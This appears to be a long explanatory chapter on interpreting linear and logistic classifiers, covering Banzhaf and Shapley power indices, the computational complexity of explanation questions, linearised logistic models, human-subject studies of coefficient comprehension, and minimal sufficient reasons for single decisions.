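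The American jurist John Banzhaf independently had the same idea in 1965. He only wanted to compare voters with each other, so he rescaled the numbers to add up to 1. Felsenthal and Machover warn against using the rescaled index to compare different rules. In the three-feature example, this index is 1/3 for every feature under both "any one" and "any two", although each feature decides twice as often under "any two".

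Computer scientists have applied the same idea to classifiers. *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015) measures a feature's influence by how often changing that feature changes the classification. If gender strongly influences which advertisements a person sees, for instance, the paper suggests that this may indicate discrimination. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) notes that in a voting setting this measure equals the Banzhaf index times a constant.

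Kulynych and Troncoso (2017), in *Feature importance scores and lossless feature pruning using Banzhaf power indices*, propose using the Banzhaf index as a measure of feature importance. They point out that deleting a feature with an index of zero changes no decisions, though it may change the scores. Such a feature may therefore still matter to someone who uses the score to estimate a probability.

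Kulynych and Troncoso tried the index on 267 heart scans, each described by 22 yes/no features. They calculated it for a small neural network and compared it with the coefficients of a lasso-penalized logistic regression. The two rankings partly agreed. But counting only over the real scans, instead of all possible combinations, showed that a feature the lasso had dropped was influential. This is weak evidence about coefficients, because the rankings came from different models and the network was more accurate (86% against 72%). The Council of Ministers is a clearer example, since its votes and indices describe the same rule.

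Counting all combinations equally means counting impossible ones. The reoffending classifiers in the section on correlated inputs have one feature for people aged 25 or under and another for people aged 46 or over, so a quarter of all combinations put somebody in both groups. Counting only real cases avoids this, and *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems* (2024) extends the index to features that depend on each other.

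Other indices give different results. The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often each voter turns a losing group into a winning one when voters join in a random order. In the three-feature example with a threshold of 2.5, A does this in four of the six orders and B in one, a ratio of 4 to 1 instead of the Banzhaf index's 3 to 1. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains that the Banzhaf index weights all combinations equally, while the Shapley approach weights them by size.

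### Shapley values of the score and the decision

The Shapley–Shubik index describes a whole rule, while *Shapley values* use the same idea to divide one case's output among its features. Starting from the average output over all cases, we reveal this case's features one at a time and note how much each one changes the expected output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

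If the features are independent and the output is the score, the order makes no difference. Revealing a feature replaces its average with its actual value, so:

Shapley value for the score = cᵢ × (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

This is the contribution relative to the average case from the section on scaling.

A feature's effect on the decision depends on the order in which we learn the features. Suppose a case has A and B but not C, the threshold is 3.5, and each feature is present in half of all cases. Before we learn any features, the chance of a positive decision is 1/2. Learning that A is present raises it to 3/4, and then learning that B is present raises it to 1, so C adds nothing. If we first learn that C is absent, the chance falls to 1/4, then A raises it to 1/2 and B raises it to 1. Averaging each feature's effect over all six orders gives 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and −1/6 for C.

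The table repeats this calculation for three thresholds. The case scores 5, so it is positive each time.

| Output | A (present) | B (present) | C (absent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, at any threshold | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Decision, threshold 2.5 | 0.42 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| Decision, threshold 3.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Decision, threshold 4.5 | 0.42 | 0.29 | −0.08 |

When the threshold is 2.5, A alone is enough and B gets almost no credit, but when it is 3.5, B gets as much credit as A. The Shapley values of the score don't depend on the threshold, so they stay the same. Someone who wants to know why a bank rejected an application should therefore check whether the explanation is for the score or for the decision.

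Shapley values of the decision are also much harder to compute than those of the score. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that with independent features, computing the Shapley values is about as hard as computing the model's average output. The average score is easy to compute by putting the average of each feature into the formula. The average decision is the share of all cases that are positive, and no known fast method computes it exactly for every linear classifier. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) finds the same contrast in a broader class of models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, and attributes it to the threshold, which makes the output nonlinear.

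The probability curve of logistic regression causes the same difficulty. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that the Shapley values of the probability are intractable even if all combinations of features are equally likely, whereas those of the log-odds take one multiplication per feature. The Shapley values of the log-odds can also be hard to compute if the features depend on each other, because revealing one feature then changes what we expect of the others. The problem can be intractable even for linear regression. Software often treats features as independent for this reason, although they rarely are in real data.

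### Which questions a computer can answer quickly

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, turn this kind of difficulty into a way of comparing models. They imagine a journal that uses a classifier to accept or reject papers, and an author who wants to know why it rejected a paper. The editor could give three kinds of answer:

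1. The journal would have accepted the paper with a better motivation and at least two fewer formulas.
2. Any paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points is rejected, whatever else is in it.
3. The journal accepts only one in 20 papers that don't cite it.

The first answer is the smallest change that would reverse the decision. The second is a *sufficient reason*, a set of the case's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. The third comes from counting how many cases with certain feature values are positive, which computer scientists call counting completions.

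Barceló and colleagues call one type of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if a computer can answer that question in fundamentally less time. A question is quick to answer if the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. It is intractable if, on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no method can answer it quickly for every model of that type. The table gives the results for a single linear classifier and a single decision tree, as compiled in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025). The features are yes/no, and for the Shapley values they are also independent.

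| Question about one case | Linear classifier | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Do these values guarantee the decision? | Quick | Quick |
| What is the smallest set of values that guarantees it? | Quick | Intractable |
| What is the smallest change that flips it? | Quick | Quick |
| How many cases that share these values are positive? | Intractable | Quick |
| What is a feature's Shapley value for the decision? | Intractable | Quick |

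The first three questions are easy to answer for a linear classifier because each feature moves the score by a fixed amount in a known direction. A set of feature values guarantees a positive decision if the score still exceeds the threshold when every other feature is set to whatever lowers the score most. Flipping features one at a time, starting with the one that moves the score furthest towards the threshold, finds the smallest change that reverses the decision. With a threshold of 2.5 and all three features present, the score is 7. Removing A lowers it to 4, and removing B as well lowers it to 2, which is below the threshold, so two changes are enough. A similar ordering finds the smallest sufficient reason.

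Counting the combinations above the threshold is different because finding one extreme combination does not show how many others there are. In a decision tree, each case ends at exactly one leaf, and a leaf reached after three yes/no questions covers an eighth of all cases. Adding up the cases covered by the positive leaves gives the count. But a tree has no comparable ordering of features for finding the smallest sufficient reason, and the number of feature sets to consider grows exponentially with the number of features.

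Neither linear classifiers nor trees are better on every question. Barceló and colleagues find that both are easier to explain than neural networks on most of their questions, which agrees with common opinion. Counting is an exception, because in the worst case it is as hard for linear classifiers as for networks. Linear classifiers and trees are also hard to compare directly, because the time needed to answer a question depends on the size of the model, and a tree that makes the same decisions as a linear classifier can be far larger.

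### Why small whole numbers help

The intractable results are about the worst case, and that case needs coefficients with many digits. For small whole numbers there is a simple method, which builds up a table of totals one feature at a time. For the five countries other than Luxembourg, the table is:

| Votes in favour | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
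| Combinations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Luxembourg decides the outcome when the other members are exactly one vote short of the quota. No combination of their votes totals 11, so Luxembourg has no influence with a quota of 12. Six combinations total 10, so it decides the outcome in six cases with a quota of 11. The table also shows that Luxembourg would have had no influence under any even quota.

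With 50 yes/no features worth at most 10 points each, there are at most 501 possible totals, and a table counting the combinations that give each total takes about 25,000 additions. Listing all the combinations would take more than 10¹⁵ steps. But each extra decimal place in the coefficients can make the table ten times longer. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is quick for linear classifiers with small whole-number coefficients, and Bassan and colleagues extend this to Shapley values of the decision. *Additive Models Explained* recommends rounding coefficients for this reason, but rounding can change some decisions, and the explanation is then exact only for the rounded classifier.

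An approximate count may also be enough, for example when a bank wants to know roughly what share of applicants with a certain income its classifier would accept. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can quickly estimate the count for a linear classifier to any chosen relative accuracy. Under standard assumptions, this is not possible for neural networks.

### Features that are sufficient for every case

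The questions so far have been about one case. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) ask which features are sufficient for every case, meaning that their values always settle the decision. In the Council, the votes of the five countries other than Luxembourg always settle the decision. Under the rule "any two features", A and B settle the decision whenever they agree, but only A, B and C together settle it in every case.

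For linear classifiers, finding the smallest set of features that is sufficient for a single case is quick, as is checking a proposed set, but both tasks are intractable when the set must be sufficient for every case. Even deciding whether a single feature can ever matter can be hard, because it depends on whether some combination of the other features brings the score close enough to the threshold for this feature to tip it. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if some of the other countries' votes added up to exactly 11, which was easy to check because those votes were small and even. In general, this is a version of the *subset-sum problem*, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total and is intractable for long lists of large numbers.

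Trees show the opposite pattern. Finding the smallest sufficient set is intractable for one case but quick for all cases together. Bassan and colleagues explain this by proving that only one sufficient set for all cases is minimal, meaning that removing any feature would make it insufficient. A single case can have many minimal sets. If a classifier requires at least 11 of 21 features and a case has all 21, any 11 of them form a smallest sufficient set, so there are 352,716 such sets.

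Bassan and colleagues take their result as support for Molnar's view that a linear classifier's weights may explain single decisions but not its overall behaviour. The result supports this view only for certain questions. They also prove that checking whether a feature is necessary in every case is quick, and that counting is intractable for linear classifiers, both for single decisions and for overall behaviour.

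Features that never matter are a problem only when features take discrete values, such as yes and no. *Additive Models Explained* shows that if features vary continuously, a feature is redundant only when its term is always zero. In a linear classifier that gives both decisions, every feature with a nonzero coefficient then matters in some case, because the other features can bring the score arbitrarily close to the threshold. Tumour size, for example, would always matter in some possible case, though it may matter for very few patients.

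### Combining two linear classifiers

Many systems combine several models by letting them vote. Bassan and colleagues show in their work on ensembles that all five questions in the table are intractable for a combination of just two linear classifiers. Counting and Shapley values are already intractable for a single linear classifier, so adding a second makes the other three intractable too.

Suppose one linear classifier accepts a case if its points total at least 100, and another accepts it if the same points total at most 100. If both must accept, a case is positive only when its points total exactly 100. Finding out whether any change could turn a negative case positive then means solving the subset-sum problem. So does checking whether the decision is negative whatever the features are, in which case the smallest sufficient reason is empty. Each classifier is simple on its own, but a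 feature that helps a case reach the first threshold can push it over the second.

Bassan and colleagues also prove that with five linear classifiers, finding the smallest sufficient reason belongs to an even harder class of problems. If the number of classifiers is unlimited, counting can be slow even when the coefficients are small. By contrast, with a fixed number of trees, four of the five questions stay quick to answer, although the time rises steeply with each additional tree. The fifth, finding the smallest sufficient reason, is intractable even for one tree.

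### Computing time and human understanding

None of these results comes from an experiment with people. Barceló and colleagues say that computing time is not the definitive meaning of interpretability, and that most definitions involve human judgement. They chose computing time because they could prove theorems about it, and then compared the theorems with what researchers already believed.

Computing time is not a reliable measure of human effort. Finding out whether a feature can ever matter is intractable in general, but with six countries a person can check all 32 combinations on paper. A computer may instantly find the smallest sufficient reason for a loan decision, but if that reason contains 40 of 60 features, few applicants could keep it in mind. The results describe how the work grows as models get larger, so they are little help in judging whether a particular model with five or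 ten features is easy to read.

They also assume that someone asks the right question and has software to answer it. A person who looks only at the coefficients 3, 2 and 2 may never wonder whether the threshold gives all three features equal influence. Software can compute the answer in a fraction of a second, but that does not show that the person would have found it or would understand the classifier better after seeing it.

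## What people can predict from a logistic model's coefficients

A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Logistic regression also turns it into a probability, by means of an S-shaped curve, and this makes its coefficients harder to use. They are in log-odds, but people usually want to know about probabilities. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 0.25 means odds of 0.25 / 0.75, or one to three. Since score minus threshold equals the log-odds:

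odds = e^(score − T)

Raising a feature by one unit adds its coefficient c to the score and therefore multiplies the odds by e^c, the *odds ratio*. This ratio is the same for every case, which is why textbooks usually explain logistic coefficients with it. The change in probability, however, depends on the case's initial probability.

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two people, Alice and Bob. A logistic model predicts the probability of some bad outcome and labels anyone at 0.5 or above high-risk. One feature has a coefficient of ln 5 (about 1.61), so each additional unit multiplies the odds by 5.

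| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Odds before | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Odds after | 0.556 | 1.667 |
| Probability after | 0.357 | 0.625 |
| Change in probability | +0.257 | +0.375 |

The same change in the same feature makes Bob high-risk but leaves Alice low-risk. It multiplies Alice's probability of the outcome by 3.6 and Bob's by 2.5, rather than multiplying both by five. Five times Bob's starting probability would be 1.25, which is impossible. An odds ratio approximates a ratio of probabilities only when the outcome is rare. For example, an odds ratio of five would raise a probability of 0.01 to 0.048.

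For a small change in a feature, the probability changes by about c × p × (1 − p) per unit, where c is the feature's coefficient and p is the current probability. This rate is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals c / 4, and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. One more unit of Alice and Bob's feature would raise someone's probability from 0.95 to only 0.99.

The arithmetic is awkward because the model outputs probabilities while its coefficients are in log-odds. In log-odds, Alice starts at −2.20 and Bob at −1.10. Adding 1.61 to each gives −0.59 and 0.51. The model classifies positive values as high-risk, so it classifies Bob as high-risk but not Alice. One addition is therefore enough to predict the classification, but predicting how much the risk changes also requires the logistic curve.

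### A survey of 36 specialists

Dervovic and colleagues tested how well people do this conversion by sending a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan, their own employer. Forty-six people replied, and the analysis included the 36 who completed the training questions and answered more than 35% of the test scenarios.

Each of the six scenarios showed a logistic regression with two features and a straight-line approximation of it. The survey did not tell respondents what kind of model either was. Respondents saw the coefficients, a case, both models' outputs for that case and a change to one feature. For each model, they had to choose whether the output would rise or fall, and whether it would do so by about 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30. They could also answer "I don't know" about the size.

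In one scenario, a feature rises by 3.455. Its coefficient in the straight-line model is 0.058, so the output rises by 0.058 × 3.455 = 0.20. Its coefficient in the logistic model is 0.301, so the log-odds rise by 0.301 × 3.455 = 1.04 and the probability rises from 0.088 to 0.214, a change of 0.13. In another scenario, the same feature rises by the same amount, but the logistic model's probability starts at 0.686 and rises by 0.17. The best answers for the logistic model are therefore "around 0.10" in the first scenario and "around 0.20" in the second, while the answer for the straight-line model is 0.20 in both.

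Respondents did slightly better at predicting the direction of the change with the straight-line model than with the logistic model (the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share of correct answers was 3 to 16 percentage points, p = 0.002). The gap was larger for the size of the change, with an interval of 23 to 50 points (p = 0.000003). Most answers about size were correct for the straight-line model. For the logistic model, the most common answer was "I don't know", followed by wrong answers, and only a few were correct.

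At the end, 13 respondents said the straight-line model was easier to reason about, one chose the logistic model, and a larger group chose neither. Many people therefore answered correctly without finding the task easy. Dervovic and colleagues suggest that systems that give explanations should also let people check their understanding of them.

The paper concludes that skilled people cannot reliably reproduce what a small logistic model does. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the survey allowed calculators but advised respondents to rely on intuition and not spend long on each question. A statistician who knew that the model was logistic could work out the right answer in a few minutes. The study does show that experience with machine learning is not enough for people to estimate these changes at a glance from unlabelled coefficients. The respondents were also volunteers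 from a single company, and none had to make a decision based on the predictions.

The small gap on direction supports using coefficients to predict which way the output moves. A coefficient's sign shows this in either model because the logistic curve doesn't change the direction.

### Replacing the curve with straight lines

The straight-line model in the survey is the remedy that Dervovic and colleagues propose, which they call a *linearised additive model*. One trains a logistic regression as usual and then replaces its curve with three straight pieces:

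probability = 1/2 + (score − T) / (2 × 2.5996), with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1

Dividing a logistic coefficient by 5.2 gives the change in probability per unit. In the example, 1.61 / 5.2 = 0.31, so Dervovic and colleagues move Alice from 0.10 to 0.41 and Bob from 0.25 to 0.56. These figures are slightly off because the starting probabilities come from the logistic curve. The linearised model would move Alice from 0.08 to 0.39 and Bob from 0.29 to 0.60. The decisions are the same with either set of figures. The curve and the line both pass through 0.5 when the score equals T, so linearising a logistic regression never changes a decision made at a cut-off of 0.5.

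The constant 2.5996 is the log-odds at which the sloping line reaches 1. Dervovic and colleagues prove that this choice minimises the squared difference from the logistic curve among all functions made of three straight pieces. The approximation differs most from the curve at its corners, by about 7 percentage points. They state the theorem for any number of features, but with two or more, the total squared error over all possible cases is infinite, so the result is best read as applying only to the curve itself. The proof also weights all log-odds values equally, so a bank whose applicants mostly have similar risks could get a closer fit with a different constant.

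Dervovic and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lost when linearised, using 24 datasets about credit and bankruptcy. They scored how well each model ranked cases by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linearising a plain logistic regression with no negative coefficients typically caused no loss to three decimal places, but that model scored below 0.57 on more than half of the datasets, so it had little accuracy to lose. On Australian credit approvals, where it worked well, its score fell from 0.926 to 0.923. More accurate models, which add up a curve for each feature, typically lost 0.003.

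Linearising also made the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies slightly less well. The average gap between them typically grew by less than 0.01, which is small compared with the gaps of around 0.1 to 0.24 that most models had, whether or not they were linearised.

The more serious problem is that the linearised model turns every probability below about 7% into 0 and every probability above about 93% into 1. A lender who sets interest rates by risk could not use it to distinguish a 1% risk of default from a 6% risk. The simple reading of the coefficients also fails in these ranges. For example, adding 1.61 to log-odds of −5 leaves the output at 0 instead of raising it by 0.31.

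How often this happens depends on the data. In one of the more accurate models, linearising gave an output of exactly 0 or 1 to about 5% of cases in a dataset on home-equity loans, but to 81% to 94% of cases in the datasets from Lending Club, an online lender. For most of those borrowers, one more unit does not always change the risk by the same amount. Dervovic and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a larger constant, which widens the sloping part but worsens the fit to the curve.

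### Decision trees compared with weights

Linearising makes a weighted sum easier to use, but a decision tree doesn't require one. For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They analysed the 930 who passed an addition test and said they had fully tried. The models used artificial data with two to five features, each named with a letter. Participants worked out a model's yes/no output for one case, then judged what it would be after a small change to one feature, without a new worksheet.

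| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed case | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Guessing would get each question right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time. If everyone who could not work out the logistic model's output guessed, only about 27% worked it out for the original case, compared with 54% for the tree. That is a poor result for a model that people call interpretable, especially since participants had a step-by-step worksheet.

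The worksheet may account for some of the difficulty. After the multiplications and the sum, participants had to calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and compare the result with 0.5. This step was unnecessary, because the result exceeds 0.5 exactly when the total is positive. The tree was presented as a flow chart that needed no arithmetic. The experiment therefore compares how the models were presented as well as the types of model.

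People did better with trees even though three of the four datasets had rotated boundaries, which a weighted sum can represent easily but a tree can only approximate. This is probably because a person checking one case follows only one path and can ignore the rest of the tree. People's accuracy fell as the number of steps along the path rose. Slack and colleagues found no such clear trend for the other two models, which they tested over a narrower range of sizes.

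In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) found that the better format for explaining a model depends on the task and the data. A neural network used six features to sort either wines or mushrooms into two types. The 340 online participants saw the network explained as a table of weights, a decision tree, or a mixture of the two. They predicted the network's answer for 40 cases, with the explanation hidden in some of them. For another 40 cases, they tried to reverse the answer by changing one feature. The weights came from a logistic regression, but participants only had to judge whether the weighted total was above or below zero, so the tasks didn't involve the probability curve.

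| Task | Decision tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict mushroom type, explanation visible | 79% | 66% |
| Predict wine type, explanation hidden | 64% | 72% |
| Reverse the network's answer for a wine | 27% | 44% |

Both kinds of explanation matched the network on 90% of the cases, so even someone who followed them perfectly would have scored about 90% on the prediction tasks.

When people had to work from memory, accuracy with the tree fell from 79% to 64% for mushrooms and from 75% to 64% for wines, while accuracy with the weights did not change significantly. Interviews with 24 students in an earlier part of the study suggest why. To use a tree from memory, they had to recall which feature came next and its exact cut-off, and some recalled the wrong one. With weights, some students multiplied and added roughly, leaving out the small terms. Others ignored the numbers and remembered only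 which way the features pushed the answer. That rough impression is easy to remember but fails in close cases, and one student said that when the total was near zero, "it is hard to decide".

Weights may have done well for wine because the relationships there were closer to straight lines than they were for mushrooms. The tree may have done well for mushrooms because it was slightly smaller than the wine tree. Participants found it hard to reverse the model's answer with either format. Even with weights, they failed on more than half of the wines. For mushrooms, the researchers found no significant difference between the formats on this task.

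Another 300 people failed a comprehension test and took no part, so these results describe the roughly half of recruits who could already read the explanations. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also review earlier comparisons, some favouring rules and others weights. A tree seems better when people can look at it while following it for one case. Weights seem better when people have to remember the model or change its answer, at least if the relationships are close to linear.

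### How many coefficients people can use

The tumour rule at the start has three coefficients, and many real models have far more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of the number of features in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear regression. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the coefficients, and the other half saw only the predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

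People who saw two coefficients were the best at guessing the model's predictions, and the difference between them and the other groups was about 12 times its standard error. People who saw eight coefficients were the worst, even though they had everything needed to calculate the predictions exactly. A second experiment with 750 people and lower, more typical American prices gave the same result. Short linear models are therefore easier to predict, but showing a longer list of coefficients can be worse than showing none.

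Of the eight coefficients, the one for the total number of rooms was negative, because total rooms is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants may have found this confusing or thought it was a mistake. If so, collinearity, not the number of coefficients, caused part of the harm. In the wine and mushroom experiment, using six weights instead of three had no significant effect, but participants only had to choose between two types. Rough impressions may be enough for that, while guessing a price requires working out the whole sum.

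People also rate longer models as slightly harder to understand. *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021) describes a survey in which people rated a linear model with 14 features as harder to understand than a model that listed six contributions and left 10% of the prediction to an unexplained black box. Such ratings measure what people find acceptable and don't test whether they can use the model correctly.

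Using fewer features may reduce accuracy, and replacing some straight lines with curves can recover it. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, estimate the mental effort of reading such a model by counting visual chunks. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three chunks, one for each stretch between turning points. They calibrated these counts against the time people needed to read and memorise the charts. Their method, also called COGAM, keeps the most informative curves, turns others into straight lines shown as single weights, and removes the rest.

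In a study with 398 people, they compared this hybrid with a short linear model and a full set of curves. They report that the hybrid can reduce mental effort without losing accuracy, or increase accuracy without adding effort. According to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, an article from the researchers' university, they also tested how well people remembered the explanations and applied them to new cases. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) studied how features of such curves, such as the number of peaks and dips, relate to the effort that 57 people reported. If difficulty is measured by mental effort, the number of coefficients is an incomplete measure of it, since one simple curve may take less effort to understand than several weights.

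### Whether understanding the model improves decisions

Predicting a model's output is useful mainly if it helps people decide when to rely on the model. In the apartment experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model estimated prices more accurately than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. The estimates of people who saw two coefficients were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw an eight-feature black box. In the first experiment, the people who saw two coefficients nevertheless reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

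Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included apartments for which the model was badly wrong. One had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In both of the first two experiments, people who could see this coefficient corrected the price less than people who saw a black box.

The effect disappeared in a third experiment, with 1,000 people, in which participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model. It returned in a fourth, with 800 people, in which participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction first. Half of the people in the fourth experiment also saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message made them correct the price more, and among them, showing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

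The researchers conclude that the coefficients took up attention that people would otherwise have given to the apartment. This fits the results, although none of the experiments measured attention directly. Their explanation suggests having people make their own estimate before they see the model and warning them about unusual cases. Showing the coefficients did not always do harm, so these experiments are a reason not to show them by default, but not a reason to make them unavailable.

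Simple linear explanations did help people compare models. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people used explanations to work out which of two black-box models was more accurate. They did best with explanations from ridge regression, the simplest method in the study. The number of features had no detectable effect on their choices. This contrasts with the apartment experiments, but choosing between two models is a different task from predicting what one will do.

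The apartment model was a linear regression, and its users were members of the public. None of these experiments had doctors or loan officers make real decisions with a logistic classifier's coefficients, which would also require them to account for the threshold and the probability curve. Specialists might notice unusual cases more easily, or they might be just as distracted by the numbers.

The researchers were the one group that found the coefficients useful in the apartment experiments. They saw that the model's coefficient for extra bathrooms was very high and used this to design the misleading apartments. With a black box, they would have had to search for such failures by trial and error. The negative weight on asthma in the pneumonia model was found in a similar way. There is stronger evidence that coefficients help people find faults in a model than that they help people judge a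 series of individual cases.

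## Giving the reasons for a single decision

A patient whom a classifier has put in the class "cancer" may ask which features decided the classification. The contributions of 9 points for size, 3 for growth and 2 for shape add up to the score of 14, but they don't show which of them were enough to pass the threshold of 10. The sufficient reasons from the section on thresholds do show this, because they guarantee the decision whatever the other features are. Here they must also be minimal, which means that dropping any member removes the guarantee. Researchers call such minimal reasons abductive explanations, or PI-explanations after the "prime implicants" of logic.

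This patient has two sufficient reasons. Size and growth contribute 12 points, which is enough even if shape adds nothing. Size and shape contribute 11, which is enough even if the tumour hasn't grown. Growth and shape together contribute only 5, and no single feature contributes more than 10. So size, which has the smallest coefficient of the three, is the only feature in both reasons.

### Finding the smallest reason

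With three features, one can try every combination. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, give a method that stays fast with many features. For a positive decision it works as follows:

1. For each feature, find the worst value, meaning the value in its permitted range that lowers the score most. This is the bottom of the range if the coefficient is positive and the top if it is negative.
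2. Calculate the feature's worst-case loss, which is cᵢ × (xᵢ − worst value).
3. Add up all the losses and subtract the margin by which the score exceeds the threshold. This gives the required total.
4. Sort the features by loss and fix them one at a time, largest loss first, until the losses of the fixed features add up to more than the required total.

On the illustrative ranges, the worst value of each of the patient's features is zero, so the losses are 9, 3 and 2, which add up to 14. The margin is 4, so the required total is 14 − 4 = 10. Fixing size prevents a loss of 9, which is not enough. Fixing growth as well raises the total to 12, so the method stops.

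The result is always a smallest reason. The two largest losses add up to at least as much as any other two, so if they fall short, every other pair does too, and the same holds for any other number of features. Sorting is the slowest step and takes time roughly proportional to n log n for n features.

A small extension lists every reason. It goes down the sorted list, first taking each feature and later going back to skip it. For the patient, it takes size and growth and reports them as a set. It then skips growth, takes shape, and reports size with shape. When it skips size, the remaining losses total only 5, which is too little, so it stops searching that branch. Every reported set is minimal. Because the procedure takes features in descending order of loss, the last one added has the smallest loss in the set. The set fell short without that feature, so it would also fall short without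 any of the others.

For a numeric feature, a reason need not fix the exact value. A larger tumour only raises the score, so the patient's first reason is really a rule:

size ≥ 30 mm² and growth ≥ 6% means cancer, whatever the shape

A negative coefficient gives an upper limit instead. In the blood pressure example from the section on suppressors, the ill 70-year-old had a pressure of 145 and scored 110 against a threshold of 105. If pressures range from 90 to 180 and ages from 20 to 90, the losses are 55 for pressure and 10 for age. Both are larger than the margin of 5, so the only sufficient reason is "blood pressure at least 145 and age at most 70". A doctor can make sense of this because a pressure of 145 is more worrying in someone who isn't very old, whereas the coefficient for age alone was easy to misread.

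### Units, ranges and categories

These rules mean the same thing in any units. In cm², the patient's tumour measures 0.3 and its coefficient is 30, so the loss is still 9 and the rule becomes "size ≥ 0.3 cm² and growth ≥ 6%". Moving the zero point of a scale does not change the loss either. If a temperature of 38 °C has a coefficient of 3 and the lowest permitted temperature is 35 °C, the loss is 9. In Fahrenheit, it is 1.67 × (100.4 − 95), which is again 9.

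The reasons depend on the permitted ranges. Suppose the clinic never sees a tumour smaller than 20 mm². The loss for size drops to 0.3 × (30 − 20) = 3, the losses total 8 and the required total is 4. Any two of the three features now form a sufficient reason, so a reason no longer has to include size. If a feature's range has no limit on the harmful side, the feature has no worst value and belongs to every reason. Whoever sets the ranges therefore partly decides the reasons, and a rule should be reported with the ranges it assumes.

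The method needs only a small change to handle categorical features. Each category has its own number of points, and the loss is the points for the case's own category minus the lowest points for any category. Marques-Silva and colleagues illustrate this with a *naive Bayes* classifier, which treats the features as independent within each class. It is also a linear classifier, because its score is a sum of log probabilities, one for each feature. Their classifier predicts whether a listener is young or old from which of four radio stations they like. One listener likes stations 1 and 3, dislikes stations 2 and 4, and is classified as young.

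| Station | Listener's opinion | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Likes | 6.43 |
| 2 | Dislikes | 5.90 |
| 3 | Likes | 0.00 |
| 4 | Dislikes | 2.49 |

The margin is 2.56 and the required total is 12.26. Stations 1 and 2 together reach 12.33, just enough for liking the first and disliking the second to be a sufficient reason. Station 3 has no loss because liking it already lowers the score more than disliking it would. A feature that already has its worst value can never be part of a minimal reason.

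The loss also doesn't depend on the choice of reference category, because it is a difference between categories. In the wage model, "professional" has a coefficient of 0.072 or −0.019 depending on the reference, but its difference from the lowest-paid occupation is 0.163 either way.

### Thousands of reasons for one decision

Marques-Silva and colleagues tested their method on naive Bayes classifiers for 37 public datasets and tried to list every sufficient reason for each of 94,174 cases. Some cases had only one reason, while others reached the limit of a million at which the program stopped counting, so the average of 29,207.5 is an underestimate. Listing a million reasons never took more than 12 seconds. An older method, which first converts the whole classifier into a kind of decision diagram, completed the conversion for only 9 of the 37 classifiers and ran out of time or memory on the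 rest.

They also compared the reasons with the output of SHAP and of Anchors, a popular program that samples variations of a case and looks for a short rule that preserves the decision in nearly all of them. On average, SHAP took about 100 seconds per case and Anchors took 1.6 seconds, while computing a sufficient reason took tens of microseconds. The comparison favors the new method because that method uses the linear formula, whereas SHAP and Anchors treat the classifier as a black box.

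On two of the datasets, Marques-Silva and colleagues counted how often each feature appeared across all the reasons for a case, then checked whether SHAP and Anchors picked the most frequent ones. Both methods usually picked many of these features, but in more than 2,000 cases the Anchors rule contained none of them. They take this as a sign that such rules are less trustworthy. They acknowledge that the measure is only a heuristic, and a feature can appear in many reasons without being the one a user cares about.

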